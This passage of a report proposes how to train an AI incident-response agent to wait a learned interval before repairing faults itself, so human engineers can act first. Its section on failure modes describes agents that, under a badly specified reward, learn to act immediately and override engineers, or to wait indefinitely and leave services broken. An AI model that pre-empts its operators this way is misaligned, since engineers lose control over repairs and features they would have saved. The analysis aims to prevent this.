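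The agent must also choose the length of each wait at random within each level of fault severity. If it instead acts sooner on severe faults, and engineers also respond to those sooner, the long waits will mostly involve mild faults and make the engineers look slower than they are.

Finally, the trial should resemble the deployed system. Engineers who can see a countdown may take longer to act when the countdown is longer, as drivers did, and a trial that hides the waiting time wouldn't show this.

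### A proposed training procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have tried separately, and nobody seems to have tested the whole of it.

The designer would begin with a silent trial, in which the engineers handle every fault. For each incident, the log should record when the fault appeared, whether anyone was at the keyboard, when an engineer first acted, whether the repair worked, and when serious harm began. Faults that clear up by themselves need a separate category, because counting them as responses would make the engineers look faster than they are.

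The designer can use this log to estimate the response rate minute by minute. The estimates must include incidents in which no engineer ever acted. Situations that differ in important ways, such as day and night, should have separate estimates, but dividing 100 incidents into 20 categories would leave too few in each. The mathematical models then use the estimates to calculate a starting window for each kind of situation, and the designer adds a maximum length and a fallback action.

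The next stage is to train the agent in a simulation where engineers' response times come from the log. When a fault appears, the agent would set a time to act, and ordinary software should track that time. The agent would revise it only when something changes, such as a new command in the log or a jump in the error rate. This would avoid the repeated decisions that made models speak too early in the group-chat tests.

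The reward for each incident could be

reward = value of the repair that was made − loss from delay − cost of any interruptions

where the engineer's repair and the agent's have different values. With this reward, nobody has to guess what the engineer would have done if the agent had waited. The agent learns from the average result of waiting for different lengths of time.

Before the agent goes into service, the designer should test it on incidents it has not seen, using the scoring measures from the previous section. If it does no better than the best fixed window, the fixed window is preferable because it is easier to understand and predict. If the agent goes into service, it should keep lengthening the window at random in a small share of the incidents where delay is safe. Otherwise the log will become censored again, and the estimates will slowly go out of date.

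### How the training could go wrong

An agent can learn to act at once if its reward depends only on how quickly the service recovers, and not on who repairs it. The engineer's repair is then worth no more than the agent's, so waiting has no benefit and the best window is zero. In the first worked example, a window of zero would raise the true loss from 11.4 points to 20.

Human reviewers could introduce a milder form of the same error. They would easily notice an outage, but they may not realise that the agent's quick repair withdrew a feature the engineer would have saved. If they noticed that loss only half the time, the value gap would appear to be 10 points instead of 20, and the agent would learn to wait two and a half minutes instead of five.

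Simulated people can mislead in the other direction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real participants with 31 language models playing users. The models were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that developers mostly train assistants with such models, despite growing evidence that the models are poor substitutes for real users.

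Simulation can still be useful. Feng and colleagues trained one version of ReHAC with GPT-4 in the person's place and another on human data. At two of three penalty settings, the GPT-4 version worked better with real people. They suggest that GPT-4's more consistent behaviour was easier to learn from. But GPT-4 was used only to supply good answers, not to simulate a person who might be out of the room.

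Training a waiting agent with a simulated engineer who is never absent is more dangerous than training it with one who responds too quickly. If the simulated engineer in the first worked example took two minutes on average instead of four, the agent would learn a ten-minute window, which does little harm with real engineers. In the second example, if the simulated engineer always responded eventually, the agent would learn to wait indefinitely and would leave the service broken in the one in five incidents when nobody was there.

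People will also adapt to the agent, and there is little research on how. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only seven showed people and AI adapting to each other, and only ten modelled uncertainty about the person. Retraining could speed up the spiral described earlier, in which engineers get slower and windows get shorter. The designer could limit this by setting a minimum window for faults that engineers must remain able to repair.

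To find out whether shorter windows make engineers slower, a company could give some teams a two-minute window and others a five-minute one for several months, and tell each team which it has. It could then switch the agent off for a week and compare how quickly the teams respond. Choosing the window at random for each incident would not reveal this effect, because engineers who don't know which window applies will behave according to what the agent usually does, and their habits will be the same for short and long windows.
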